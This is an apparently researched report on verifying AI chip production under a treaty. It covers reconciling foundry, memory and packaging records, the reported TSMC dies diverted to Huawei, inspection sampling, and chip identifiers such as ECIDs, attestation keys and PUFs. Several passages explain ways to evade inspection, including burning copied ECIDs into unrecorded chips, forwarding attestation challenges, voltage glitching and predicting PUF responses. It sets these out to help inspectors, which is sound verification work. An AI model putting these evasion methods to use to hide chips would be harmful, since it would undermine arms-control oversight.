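Epoch AI names three sources of uncertainty in that comparison: estimating how many chips each designer sold, converting chips into wafers and memory, and converting inventory from dollars into chips. The last can be very uncertain. AMD, for example, doesn't say how much of its inventory is AI chips, so Epoch AI assumes 15 to 70 per cent. At those shares, AMD's $2.5 billion of finished goods in March 2026 included between $375 million and $1.75 billion of AI chips. A warehouse list of package codes would show how much of the inventory was AI chips.

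| Source of error | In an outside estimate | With factory records |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and product mix | Inferred from earnings statements, analysts and the press | Not needed |
| Die and packaging yield | Assumed ranges | Counted |
| Packaging capacity | Interpolated between year-end figures | Not needed |
| Production date | Assumed to be weeks before the sale | Date of final test |
| Unsold chips | Converted from dollars or taken from press reports | Counted in the warehouse |
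| Definition of an AI chip | Remains | Remains |
| Firms that share no data | Remains | Remains |
| Missing, repeated or wrong entries | Not applicable | New source of error |

Revising the model can also change an estimate. Epoch AI's estimate of how many TPUs Google had received rose by 5.28 per cent solely because Epoch updated its model. An auditor may also correct a count, but can trace each correction to particular packages.

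Records would also make it easier to interpret gaps in the estimates. Epoch subtracts the memory used in the four big American designers' chips from the estimated world supply and calls the remainder "Other". In the last quarter of 2024, that remainder was 36 per cent of the supply, worth about $2.65 billion. It could include memory for other designers, stock held by partners and errors in the model. Epoch convincingly explains it by Chinese firms' stockpiling of memory before American export limits took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone sent them about 7 million stacks that December, which would be enough for 1.75 million chips with four stacks each, like Huawei's Ascend 910B. With Samsung's delivery records, an auditor could list those stacks by customer and ask each customer how many it had left.

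Firms that share no records could easily become the largest source of error. Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates for Huawei's output, which it puts at about 600,000 of the newer Ascend 910C chips in 2025. A 20 per cent error in that figure would be 120,000 chips, and checking TSMC's records more carefully would not reduce it. Epoch also leaves out several smaller designers, which it thinks account for less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. One of them, Meta, has said that it uses hundreds of thousands of its own chips, though most are probably much weaker than an H100. Whether these chips belong in the balance depends on how the treaty defines an AI chip.

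The errors in the records themselves should be much smaller, but they can still add up. A million packages would take about 219 batches like the one in the example. If each batch had an unexplained gap of 20 packages, sometimes too many and sometimes too few, most of the gaps would cancel out and the total would typically be off by about 300:

*20 × √219 ≈ 300*

If all the gaps were in the same direction, they would add up to about 4,400 chips, which matters because a serious violation might require only thousands. The cause could be a faulty scanner at the memory maker's loading dock, but someone steadily hiding chips would produce the same pattern.

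## Finding production that the records omit or misstate

An auditor who compares the firms' records will notice missing chips only if at least one firm recorded them. If the foundry, the packager and the memory maker all leave out the same chips, their totals will still agree. For any possible lie, the auditor should therefore ask which other records would also have to be false, and who keeps them.

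### What else would have to be false

| False record | Effect on the production figure | Other records that would have to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Lot never entered | Too low | Wafer purchases, machine logs, invoices, packager's receipts and test results |
| Good dies recorded as failures | Too low | Tester's files, designer's yield data, scrap records, packager's receipts |
| AI chip recorded as another product | Too low for AI chips, though the total for all chips is right | Wafer maps, records of masks and test programs, designer's orders, packager's records |
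| False customer | Usually none | Customer's stock and sales, payments, delivery records |
| Several firms agree on the same false figures | Too low | Only those that firms outside the agreement keep |

Omitting an entire lot of wafers from the records requires more cooperation than other kinds of falsification, because many people at several firms would have to keep quiet. The wafers still came from a silicon supplier, went through hundreds of process steps on machines that log each wafer, and ended up at a packager that needed memory and substrates to package the chips.

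Recording good dies as failures takes much less falsification than hiding whole wafers, because every wafer count stays correct. The chip's designer is the firm most likely to object, since it generally pays by the wafer and would want to know why its yield was low.

Inspectors could also check the scrap. The machine that picks good dies off a sawn wafer normally leaves the failed ones on the film. If a place is empty where the wafer map shows a failed die, someone took the die. Inspectors could compare the film with the map if the foundry or packager kept its used film frames for a few months.

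An AI chip recorded as a phone processor would be fairly easy to spot, since a wafer holds about 60 large AI dies but several hundred phone processors. An AI chip recorded as another large chip, such as a network switch, would be harder to spot, but the auditor could look for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which few other products need.

Memory can also be shipped under a false description. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis from the firm SemiAnalysis, reports that HBM continued to reach China after the American ban of December 2024 because suppliers shipped it attached to chips that didn't work. The buyer presumably wanted only the memory. SemiAnalysis believes these shipments stopped after it exposed them. If this one firm's account is right, an auditor who counted only loose HBM stacks in the trade records would have missed the shipments.

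### The TSMC dies that went to Huawei

The best-documented case of a false record concerns the customer's identity rather than the number of chips made. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, although American export rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, Sophgo had ordered a chip closely resembling the Ascend 910, which TSMC had originally made for Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and Sophgo denied any link to Huawei.

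The House Select Committee on China calls Sophgo a front company and says TSMC made roughly $500 million worth of wafers that Sophgo ordered as its own products and then diverted to Huawei.

The best-sourced number of dies is "more than 2 million", which government officials gave to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* repeats it with the caution "if true". TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (2025) cites a Reuters report in which analysts put the number of matching chips at nearly 3 million, and Patel and colleagues estimate more than 2.9 million. The House committee writes of "millions" of dies but cites SemiAnalysis, so it isn't an independent source. These figures are consistent with each other, but the gap between 2 million and 2.9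 million dies is enough for 450,000 two-die packages.

The reported value of the order doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a wafer cost $10,000. Then $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, and at CSIS's estimate of 80 dies per wafer, these would hold 4 million dies:

*2 million ÷ 4 million = 50%*

*2.9 million ÷ 4 million ≈ 73%*

Both yields are within the range that Epoch AI considers normal for advanced processes. TSMC presumably knows the exact yield but doesn't seem to have published it.

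TSMC's records probably had the right number of wafers and were wrong only about the customer. Nothing public suggests that TSMC left these wafers out, and it had good reason to record wafers it was charging for. Even the customer's name was accurate in a narrow sense, because Sophgo did place the orders. If the committee is right, the lie was about who would use the chips, and TSMC's files may not contain any evidence of it. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025) quotes the company's annual report as saying that its role "inherently limits its visibility" into the use of its chips.

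The product description may have been wrong too. The committee says that before the foundry rule, front companies could lie to chipmakers about a chip's specifications. If the description was wrong, an auditor who relied on the product list might have missed more than 2 million AI dies, even though the records included every wafer. TSMC could have compared the order with Huawei's old design, if it still had the file and its contracts allowed the comparison.

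A full chip balance would probably have revealed the problem. The dies left TSMC unpackaged, so Sophgo would have had to show an auditor either the finished packages or a very large store of dies. CSIS says 2 million dies are enough for 1 million Ascend 910Cs, which have two dies each, but its industry sources put packaging yield at about 75 per cent. That would leave about 750,000 working chips, all of which should count as Chinese production. Taiwan would record only an export of components, and no packager would have declared receiving them.

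The legal outcome is still open. In April 2025, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) relayed a Reuters report that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the American investigation. TrendForce explains that fines can reach twice the value of the unauthorised transactions, so a $1 billion fine would be consistent with an order of about $500 million. The House committee was still calling the penalty "potential" in August 2026.

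The physical evidence is stronger than the evidence on numbers. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that, a year after the first discovery, TechInsights took apart several samples of the newer Ascend 910C and concluded that TSMC had made those dies too. Opening a few packages can establish who made the dies, but not how many exist.

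### The doubts about Samsung's yields

In February 2022, SamMobile (2022) and other outlets reported that Samsung was investigating whether current and former executives had falsified its foundry's yield figures for the 5- and 4-nanometre processes to hide problems. The company also reportedly wanted to know what had happened to the money it had set aside to improve yields.

Wccftech's *Samsung Investigating Fraudulent 4nm Advanced Chip Technology Yields* quotes an unnamed Samsung official, via a Korean outlet, as saying that people began to question the yields the foundry was supposed to have reached because deliveries were struggling to keep up with orders. Samsung replied that it carries out such management reviews regularly, and declined to give details.

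In June 2022, Samsung replaced ten senior executives in its chip division, including the head of the foundry business. KED Global's *Samsung Elec. executes surprise chip executive reshuffle* (2022), again citing unnamed sources, attributes this to the disappointing yield of a new phone processor. Replacing executives over poor results doesn't establish fraud, and Samsung doesn't appear to have published any conclusion about falsified figures, so the allegation remains unproven.

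Even if it were true, it would not show that anyone had altered a wafer map. Executives could have put a false percentage in a presentation while the test files were correct. This is a good reason for an auditor to ask for the individual test results and calculate the yield independently.

The alleged lie was also an overstatement of yields, whereas a country that wanted to hide chips would understate them. When yields are overstated, customers soon notice that they have received fewer dies than they were promised. If yields were understated, customers would still receive everything the foundry said it had made, so late deliveries wouldn't expose the lie. The designer could compare the reported yield with what it expected for the process, but an unusually low yield wouldn't prove that the foundry had lied.

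### Measurements that don't rely on the firm's records

In his sketch of chip accounts, Baker assumed that a fab might report its machines honestly but under-report what they made. He proposed three measures against this:

- instruments on the chipmaking machines, or on their power supply, to monitor how much they produce
- monitoring of the fab's purchases, to look for undeclared materials
- continuous monitoring of the site's exits, to look for undeclared shipments

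The last of these has a precedent in nuclear arms control. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock for nearly 13 years.

Baker thinks inspections could have at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting each attempted violation if they combined instruments on the machines, searches for undeclared machines, spot checks at data centres and a waiting period before owners destroy old chips. This figure is his judgement from nuclear experience. He doesn't estimate how many chips such a system could miss, and nobody seems to have published a trial of one in a chip factory.

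The invented batch from the earlier reconciliation gives a rough idea of how precise the measures could be. It turned 250 wafers into 4,560 packages, so at the same rates, 10,000 unrecorded packages would need:

| Item | Amount for 10,000 packages | How well a count of it limits output |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers | About 550 | Poorly, because other products use most of them |
| Photomasks | One set, which may already exist | Shows which chips the fab can make, not how many |
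| Exposures with each mask | About 33,000 | Closely for wafers, but not for good dies |
| Package substrates | About 10,500 | To within packaging losses of about 5 per cent |
| HBM stacks | About 84,000 | To within packaging losses of about 5 per cent |

**Blank wafers.** A few firms make most of the world's 12-inch wafers, so inspectors could get delivery figures without asking the foundry. These figures would reveal a large secret production line but not a small one, because not every wafer becomes a product and the count would have a margin of error. If a fab bought 600,000 wafers a year and inspectors could account for all but 1 per cent, the missing 6,000 would be enough for about 109,000 AI packages.

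A photomask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip. Each product needs its own set of dozens of masks, so a list of a fab's masks shows which products it is equipped to make. Such a list would have been a useful check on an order like Sophgo's. But it doesn't show how many chips the fab made, because one mask can print thousands of wafers and a fab could use the same masks for hidden chips as for declared ones. A duplicate set that the designer can't explain would be more suspicious than a single set.

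**Lithography logs.** The lithography machine uses light to print a mask's pattern on one part of the wafer at a time. A large AI die nearly fills the area the machine can expose at once, so each wafer needs about 60 exposures per layer. If the machine logs which mask it used, an auditor can divide the number of exposures made with that mask by 60 to estimate the number of wafers.

Rework inflates a wafer count calculated from exposures, but a reprint adds exposures only at the layer that went wrong, while an unrecorded wafer adds them at every layer. The auditor can therefore calculate the number of wafers separately for each layer and use the lowest result as an upper limit. If the layer that gives this result had little rework, the limit could be within 1 per cent of the true number.

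This makes the lithography log the most precise measure of wafer output, provided no one has falsified it. The foundry runs the machine and could presumably alter the log. Inspectors would get a more trustworthy count from their own sealed counter on the machine, which seems to be roughly what Baker had in mind.

The number of machines is a much weaker guide to output than the number of exposures. In December 2024, industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, China's leading foundry, had enough lithography machines for 85,000 advanced wafers a month at two fabs. It was making only about 20,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometre process, because it was short of other equipment. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 85,000 includes capacity for older 14-nanometre chips. Still, an estimate of 7-nanometre output based only on the number of lithography machines could have been several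 times too high.

Inspectors who know the exact number of wafers still need the yield to calculate the number of good dies. CSIS's sources said that about 20 per cent of SMIC's Ascend dies were fully functional, while the Financial Times reported around 40 per cent. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that worked at reduced performance. For 1,000 wafers with 80 dies each, the two yields give 16,000 and 32,000 good dies, so inspectors who used the wrong yield could be off by a factor of two.

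**Package substrates.** Each package needs exactly one substrate, usually with a layout specific to one product. An outside supplier often makes the substrates, which gives the auditor a count that the foundry and packager don't control. The packager in the example used 4,800 substrates for 4,560 finished chips because 240 packages failed. If inspectors also count the failed packages, they can set a tighter limit on how many chips were made. Auditors can use HBM in the same way, with eight stacks per package. Either count can also help them detect good dies recorded as scrap, which they can't do by counting wafers.

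A fab's total electricity use is unlikely to reveal a small amount of unrecorded production, because much of the power goes to clean rooms and cooling, which run whether or not wafers are being processed. If a plant makes a million packages a year, making another 10,000 would take about 1 per cent more wafers and perhaps half a per cent more electricity. A hot summer could easily raise electricity use by more than that. Meters on individual machines would detect extra production better, since a machine draws more power when it is working, but an exposure counter would be better still.

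Inspectors at a fab's gates would have to search nearly everything that left the site, because chips are far easier to hide than missiles. The 550 wafers for 10,000 packages would fit into 22 standard carriers, which is one van load, whereas missile inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile. Inspectors could still be useful at a fab where all outgoing wafers pass through a few monitored doors, as long as someone has checked the building for other exits.

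Exposure counters and monitored gates cover only the machines and buildings that inspectors know about. To find undeclared machines in a declared fab, Baker suggests inspections, checks of the building's layout for secret rooms, and monitoring of equipment purchases. To find undeclared fabs, he suggests satellites, equipment makers' sales records, and inspections of suspicious sites.

Inspectors would also have to track machines that move between fabs. According to CSIS's sources, Huawei moved stockpiled American-built equipment from three other sites in China to SMIC's most advanced fab. A list based only on SMIC's purchases would have left those machines out.

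### Chips that stay locked until the designer activates them

Chip designers also have reason to worry about unrecorded production, because a dishonest foundry could make extra chips and sell them. In 2001, Farinaz Koushanfar and Gang Qu proposed a defence they called hardware metering. In the simplest form, the designer gives every chip a unique number and can later check whether a chip on the market is one it ordered. The stronger form, active metering, keeps each chip locked until the designer unlocks it.

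One way to lock a chip is to add logic gates called XOR gates to its design. Each takes a signal from the original circuit and one bit of a secret key. If the key bit is 0, the signal passes through unchanged, and if it is 1, the gate flips it. The designer also hides an inverter, which always flips the signal, behind some of the gates. The chip then works only if the key has a 1 for each gate with an inverter and a 0 for every other gate. With 128 gates, there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, too many to try one by one.

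The foundry could copy a key from one chip to the next, so each chip also needs its own lock. A 2008 scheme called EPIC, by Jarrod Roy, Koushanfar and Igor Markov, works roughly like this:

1. When the chip first powers up, it generates a pair of random numbers, one public and one private. The private one never leaves the chip.
2. The foundry or test house sends the public number to the designer.
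3. The designer uses it to encrypt the secret key, sends back the result and records one activation.
4. The chip decrypts the message with its private number and unlocks. The message is useless to any other chip.

The designer's log is then a count that the foundry doesn't control. In the invented batch, 4,656 packages with two dies each reach final test, so the designer would record 9,312 activations if activation happened then. Subtracting the 192 dies in the 96 packages that fail leaves 9,120 dies in 4,560 finished chips. If the test house had to unlock dies before wafer test instead, the log would include thousands of dies that failed, and the auditor would need the test results to subtract them.

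In 2015, Pramod Subramanyan, Sayak Ray and Sharad Malik showed that an attacker who has the locked circuit and one working chip can break most of the locking schemes known at the time. The attacker looks for inputs on which different keys would give different outputs, tries them on the working chip and discards every key that would give the wrong output. A foundry necessarily has the circuit, and it can buy a working chip. Researchers have since designed locks to resist this attack and found ways to break some of them.

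A complicit designer is a bigger problem, because it can activate chips without logging them. Nvidia could do this to help the American government hide chips, for example, or Huawei to help the Chinese government. A treaty could require a second activation message from an international body, so that neither the body nor the designer could unlock a chip alone. But the designer might build the chip so that it can be unlocked without the second message, and inspectors would have to examine the design to rule this out.

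No leading AI chip is publicly known to use active metering, and designers can't add it to existing chips. It would be most useful where the foundry is under suspicion but the designer isn't, for example if a government pressured a foundry that makes chips for foreign customers.

### How much agreement between firms is worth

Suppose a government wants to hide some chips, and each of three firms has a 10 per cent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all three falsify their records is:

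*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%*

If one owner decides for all three sets of records, the chance is 10 per cent, and the second and third sets add nothing. These numbers are invented, but they show why an auditor should care more about who controls the records than about how many sets there are.

TSMC's suppliers and customers are largely independent of it. Its customers compete with each other and come from many countries, its lithography machines come from the Netherlands, and much of the HBM comes from South Korea. Hiding a production lot would require false entries in the books of firms that have little reason to protect TSMC and much to lose if exposed. If TSMC's wafer count, SK hynix's deliveries and a Japanese supplier's substrate count all fit the same number of packages, that is strong evidence that the number is correct.

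Comparing wafer, memory and packaging records is a slightly weaker check than it would be if the three sources were independent. TSMC both makes and packages many of the dies, so the wafer and packaging records for those dies come from one firm. The designer also orders the wafers, memory and packaging, and a customer as large as Nvidia has influence over all of its suppliers.

China could also object that most of these firms are in the United States or in places that depend on it for their security, so Washington might persuade all of them to leave the same chips out of their records. That would be hard to keep secret among so many companies, and some of them want to keep their Chinese customers. Even so, matching records would probably convince a European government more easily than the Chinese one, and China could reasonably ask for exposure counters and its own inspectors at the gates.

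Huawei is bringing more of its supply chain under its own control. Patel and colleagues say Huawei aims to own the production of processor dies, memory and packaging, and has set up a company to make chipmaking machines. They also believe it owns and operates several fabs that are nominally separate firms. SMIC makes most of Huawei's chips for now, and CSIS's sources say Huawei has more leverage over SMIC than any other chip designer. Beijing could also give orders to any of these firms. If SMIC's die count matched the packager's receipts and a Chinese memory maker's deliveries, this would rule out ordinary mistakes but would be only weak evidence against deliberate concealment.

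For chips like these, inspectors would have to give more weight to evidence that China doesn't control, which until recently included evidence about some of the main components. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks from abroad, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. Inspectors could check that estimate against the delivery records of Samsung and other foreign suppliers without Beijing's help. They could also use TSMC's records to check how many dies went through Sophgo.

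This outside check is getting weaker. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year and of TSMC's dies by about mid-2026. Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, uses Huawei's own custom memory, and Epoch AI expects it to rely much more on dies made in China. Foreign firms would then have records of few of the parts in the chips, though they would have records of many of the machines in the factories.

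## Checking the records against physical chips

Even if the records of several firms agree, inspectors would still have to compare them with real chips. They can pick an entry in the records and look for the chip, or pick a chip and look for its entry. Accountants checking a warehouse do both, because each method catches errors the other misses.

### From record to chip, and from chip to record

A record-to-chip test checks whether recorded chips exist. Inspectors pick an entry at random and ask to see the chip. For the invented package P31-000418, they would find out who bought it, travel to the data centre and read the number in the chip. A firm that had padded its records with chips it never made would fail, and the test would also reveal chips that had left their declared location.

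In a chip-to-record test, inspectors pick a chip in a data centre, read its number and ask the factory for the matching entry, with proof that the entry belongs to a root the factory published earlier. This tests whether the records are complete. If a chip has no entry, someone probably made it without recording it or removed its entry before the factory published the root.

The chip-to-record test matters more for a chip balance, because a country that wants to hide chips leaves them out of its records. In the first balance, all 50,000 reported chips were real, so a record-to-chip test would find nothing wrong.

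The record-to-chip test also takes more work. Factory records don't show where a chip is now, so inspectors would have to trace it through sales records and data-centre inventories. They will fail to find some chips for innocent reasons, such as when a repair shop replaced a chip and shredded the old one. If inspectors treated every chip they couldn't find as a false entry, honest countries would regularly fail the test.

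### How many chips to check

Both tests can use the same calculation as the earlier sample of 300 sealed entries. For any false fraction *f* and any number of random checks *n*, the chance of finding at least one false item is:

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a true item, and (1 − *f*)ⁿ is the chance that all of them do. For a 95 per cent chance of finding a false item, inspectors need:

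*n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f)*

| Share of false items | False items in a stock of a million | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the stock, so 299 checks work as well for five million chips as for one million. But 1 per cent of five million is 50,000 chips, and to catch 10,000 false items in the larger stock, inspectors would need 1,497 checks.

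If 299 checks find no problem, inspectors can be fairly confident that less than 1 per cent of a million chips are false. That could still be almost 10,000 chips, about as many as the country hid in the first balance. Inspectors may also fail to recognise a false item. If they recognise only 80 per cent of them, they need 373 checks instead of 299 for the same confidence.

Inspectors must choose at random from all the chips, not just those at sites that are easy to reach. Suppose a country's chips are spread evenly across 100 sites, and one site holds only unrecorded chips. If inspectors visit ten sites and check 30 chips at each, they have only a 10 per cent chance of picking the bad site. Checking three chips at every site also takes 300 checks and would certainly catch it.

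The lost computing time would cost little. If each check took a server with eight chips offline for two hours, 2,995 checks would take up about 48,000 chip-hours, worth roughly $144,000 at $3 an hour. The inspectors would cost more. Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections effective for export controls but would reserve them for high-risk exports because they are so labour-intensive. Video inspections are cheaper, though an owner could stage them or fake them with AI.

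### Chips that inspectors never reach

The formula covers only the chips that inspectors can choose from. In the first balance, 135,000 chips were at declared sites and 10,000 were hidden. If the hidden chips were mixed in with the others, 6.9 per cent of the chips would have no entry, and 42 checks would give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If they are in a secret data centre instead, every chip at the declared sites has an entry:

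*1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ = 0*

The chance stays at zero even if inspectors check all 135,000.

American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, over suspected diversion to China, which Megaspeed denies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* quotes Huang as saying that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its GPUs. Even a perfect count of known deployments can't rule out chips elsewhere unless Nvidia also compared the count with the number Megaspeed bought. Nvidia may well have made that comparison, but it doesn't appear to have published the figures.

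Baker recounts that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the inspection system. Inspectors now also use tips from national intelligence agencies to identify suspicious sites.

A tip, a defector or a customs seizure could give inspectors access to chips outside the declared sites. A single genuine chip with no entry in the factory records would prove that the records were incomplete, but it wouldn't show how many other chips were missing from them.

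Firms already match seized or discovered hardware to records in a simpler way. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article from the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET, relays a Bloomberg report that Nvidia Blackwell hardware had turned up in a Shanghai data centre. The server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. The article doesn't say what number Gigabyte used to identify them. The record covered the sale but not the servers' later journey to China.

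### Reading the number in a chip

The ECID, which typically encodes a die's lot, wafer and position, is stored in fuses inside the package. Cankaya explains that an inspector can read it without opening the package, by connecting a standard adapter to the four or five pins of the chip's test port. For a chip that follows the ECID standard, the process is roughly this:

1. The inspector's equipment sends the chip the code for the ECIDCODE instruction.
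2. The chip copies its number from the fuses into a register.
3. The equipment reads the register one bit at a time.
4. The inspector decodes the number and looks for it in the foundry's records.

The inspector needs the designer's help even to read a chip's ECID, because each designer chooses its own instruction code and number format. A package with two processor dies may have two ECIDs. Reading both lets the inspector check the pair against the genealogy record, which lists which two dies belong together.

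One possible obstacle to reading the ECID in a working data centre is a locked test port. The designer may have locked it before selling the chip, since attackers can use such ports too. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists what a security check on one of its GPUs reports, includes a field for the state of the debugging functions. Customers with valuable AI models on their chips presumably want those functions switched off, and a lock that does this might also block access to the ECID.

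The server maker may not have connected the test pins to anything an inspector can reach. Even if it did, the inspector would probably have to shut down the server and pull it out of the rack. The barcode on the package is also hard to read, because a heatsink or a liquid-cooled plate covers it.

The alternative is to read identifiers through the chip's software. Nvidia's standard command-line tool, nvidia-smi, displays a data-centre GPU's serial number and a longer identifier called a UUID. According to the tool's manual, the serial number matches the one printed on the circuit board, while the UUID doesn't correspond to any physical label. Nvidia doesn't seem to document a way for outsiders to read the lot, wafer and die position of an H100 or its successors.

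The driver that reports a chip's serial number runs on the owner's computer, so a dishonest owner could alter it to display a different chip's number. Inspectors could avoid this by starting the server from their own drive, but they would still have to trust the firmware inside the GPU, which Nvidia writes.

### Altering or copying a fuse

Inspectors also need to know how hard a chip's number is to fake, because reading a number doesn't prove that it belongs to the chip. Numbers stored in fuses are fairly hard to alter because a blown fuse can't be restored. If an unblown fuse stands for 0 and a blown one for 1, an attacker can turn a 0 into a 1 but can't turn it back.

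Wafer 13 of the invented lot is numbered 001101 in six-digit binary. An attacker could change this number to 15 (001111) or 29 (011101) by blowing more fuses, but not to 12 (001100). The attacker could reach seven other numbers in total, but only 15 is possible in a lot of 25 wafers, so any of the other six would reveal the forgery.

The designer can rule out even that change by also storing the number of zeros, a method called a Berger code. The number 001101 has three zeros, so another set of fuses would hold 011, which is 3 in binary. After the change to 15 there are two zeros, so the attacker would also have to change the stored count to 010, which would require restoring a blown fuse. It isn't publicly known whether any AI chip has this protection.

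An attacker who wanted an arbitrary new number would have to rebuild the circuit. Cankaya says this requires removing the packaging above the die and then using a focused ion beam, which can cut and rebuild microscopic wiring. A laboratory could look for surface damage or traces of acid, though he found no published work showing that acid traces reveal this kind of tampering. If the job took a day per chip, one machine would need 27 years to alter 10,000 chips. The process would also ruin some chips, but the time alone makes large-scale alteration implausible.

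It would be much easier for a dishonest foundry to make 10,000 unrecorded chips and burn the ECIDs of 10,000 recorded ones into them. Every copy would pass the chip-to-record test, because its ECID is in the records.

Inspectors could expose a copy by finding two chips with the same number, but random checks are a poor way to do so. With a million recorded chips and 10,000 copies, 2,995 checks have only about an 8 per cent chance of including both chips in a pair. Inspectors would need about 17,500 checks to reach 95 per cent. Collecting the numbers of all the chips in declared data centres and searching the list for duplicates would work better. But if the copies were in a secret data centre, inspectors would never see both chips in any pair.

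Someone may also be able to get around a fuse without changing it. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) attacked Nvidia's Tegra X2 processor. Nvidia had used fuses to disable a program meant only for factory testing. The team briefly disturbed the chip's power supply, which made it run the program anyway and gave them full control of the chip. The attack is little evidence of how well newer data-centre GPUs would resist, but it shows that inspectors can't assume a chip's software always runs according to its fuse settings.

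### Secret keys and certificates

A private key gives stronger proof of a chip's identity than a number that anyone can read and copy. The chip holds the key, which should never leave it, and the designer signs a certificate for the matching public key. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the private key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. A cheat can't reuse an old answer, because the next inspector will send a different number.

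Nvidia already has such a system. The introduction to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service describes a cloud service that compares evidence of a GPU's identity and software with trusted reference values and signs the result, a process called attestation. Nvidia launched the service in July 2023, and it has supported the H100 from the start.

A valid answer shows that something with access to the private key responded just now, but the responder might not be the chip in front of the inspector. An owner could forward the random number to a genuine chip in another building and send back its answer. In an on-site check, inspectors could prevent this by disconnecting the server from every network and plugging in their own laptop.

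A remote check could measure how long the answer takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shanghai is some 3,700 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 37 milliseconds to answer a computer in Kuala Lumpur. If the answer comes back in 10 milliseconds, whatever holds the key is within 1,000 kilometres of that computer. Avellar and Grunewald recommend this as a cheap first check, followed by a visit or a video inspection if something looks wrong. A switched-off chip can't answer, and they note that the check reveals little about chips during shipping and storage.

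The other way to cheat is to extract the key. In October 2025, American researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that obtained attestation keys from Intel server processors by tapping the memory modules with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The same method would be hard to use on an AI chip because its HBM is inside the package. But the attack is a reason not to assume that any key is impossible to steal, and someone with a stolen key could make a computer without an AI chip respond as if it were one.

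Certificates also make everyone depend on the designer. Intel's service for checking Nvidia GPUs can run the verification locally, but it still gets the reference values and the status of the certificates from Nvidia. A Chinese inspector might reasonably object to that. Nvidia could also issue valid certificates for chips it had left out of its production records. A treaty could make such omissions riskier by requiring designers to publish a root for their list of certificates, as foundries would for their records. An inspector who found a working certificate that wasn't on the list would then have evidence against the designer.

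### Fingerprints from manufacturing

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that measures tiny manufacturing differences. One common type uses ordinary memory cells. Each cell settles at 0 or 1 when the chip powers up, and slight imbalances in their transistors make many cells settle at the same value nearly every time. The resulting pattern differs from chip to chip.

The pattern varies somewhat between readings, so inspectors would look for a close match. If the factory recorded 1,000 cells, a later reading of the same chip might differ in 50 of them, while a reading of another chip would differ in about 500. An inspector could accept any reading with fewer than 200 differences. More often, the chip corrects the errors internally and turns the pattern into a secret key, which it then uses as described above.

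A PUF protects against a foundry that burns the same number into two chips, because the foundry can't choose the pattern in which the memory cells settle. But that pattern contains no lot or wafer number, so a PUF can show which entry a chip belongs to only if someone measured the chip at the factory and stored the result, or a key derived from it, with the chip's other records.

The word "unclonable" is also too strong. Some PUFs produce responses to a large number of different inputs instead of giving one pattern. In *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010) used machine learning to predict the responses of several such designs. A few thousand observed responses from a simple design were enough to predict new ones with about 99 per cent accuracy. In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) physically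 copied a memory-based PUF by altering a second chip with a focused ion beam until it gave the same response as the original.

The machine-learning attack is more worrying for an inspector, because software could repeat the predicted answers for any number of fake chips. Physically copying a single chip took specialised laboratory work, so disguising thousands that way would be slow.

| Identifier | What a correct answer shows | How someone could fake it | What might expose the fake |
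|---|---|---|---|
| ECID in fuses | The reported number is in the records | Burn the number into another chip, or alter the software that reports it | A second chip with the same number, or a direct reading through the test port |
| Key with a certificate | Something with the private key answered | Steal the key, or forward the question to another chip | One key answering in two places, or a test without network access |
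| PUF | The response matches the one measured at the factory | Predict the response, or physically alter another chip to match | A fresh set of questions, or signs that someone opened the package |

The methods work best together. The ECID links a chip to a die in the foundry's records, and a key or PUF makes it much harder to pass off one chip as another. The factory would have to record both in the same entry.

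### Signing each change of custody

Checking records against physical chips would be much easier if each owner had documented where the chip went next. Cankaya points to a 2019 scheme by Zhang and Guin in which each firm in the supply chain signs the chip's ECID and a record of the handover. The signatures trace the chip from the factory to its final location.

For the invented package, the packager might sign a statement that it sent P31-000418, with its two ECIDs, to a server maker on 20 November 2025. The server maker would read the ECIDs on arrival and sign for them, then sign again when it shipped the server. If a chip changed hands five times and each handover required two 64-byte signatures, its signatures would take up 640 bytes, or 640 megabytes for a million chips.

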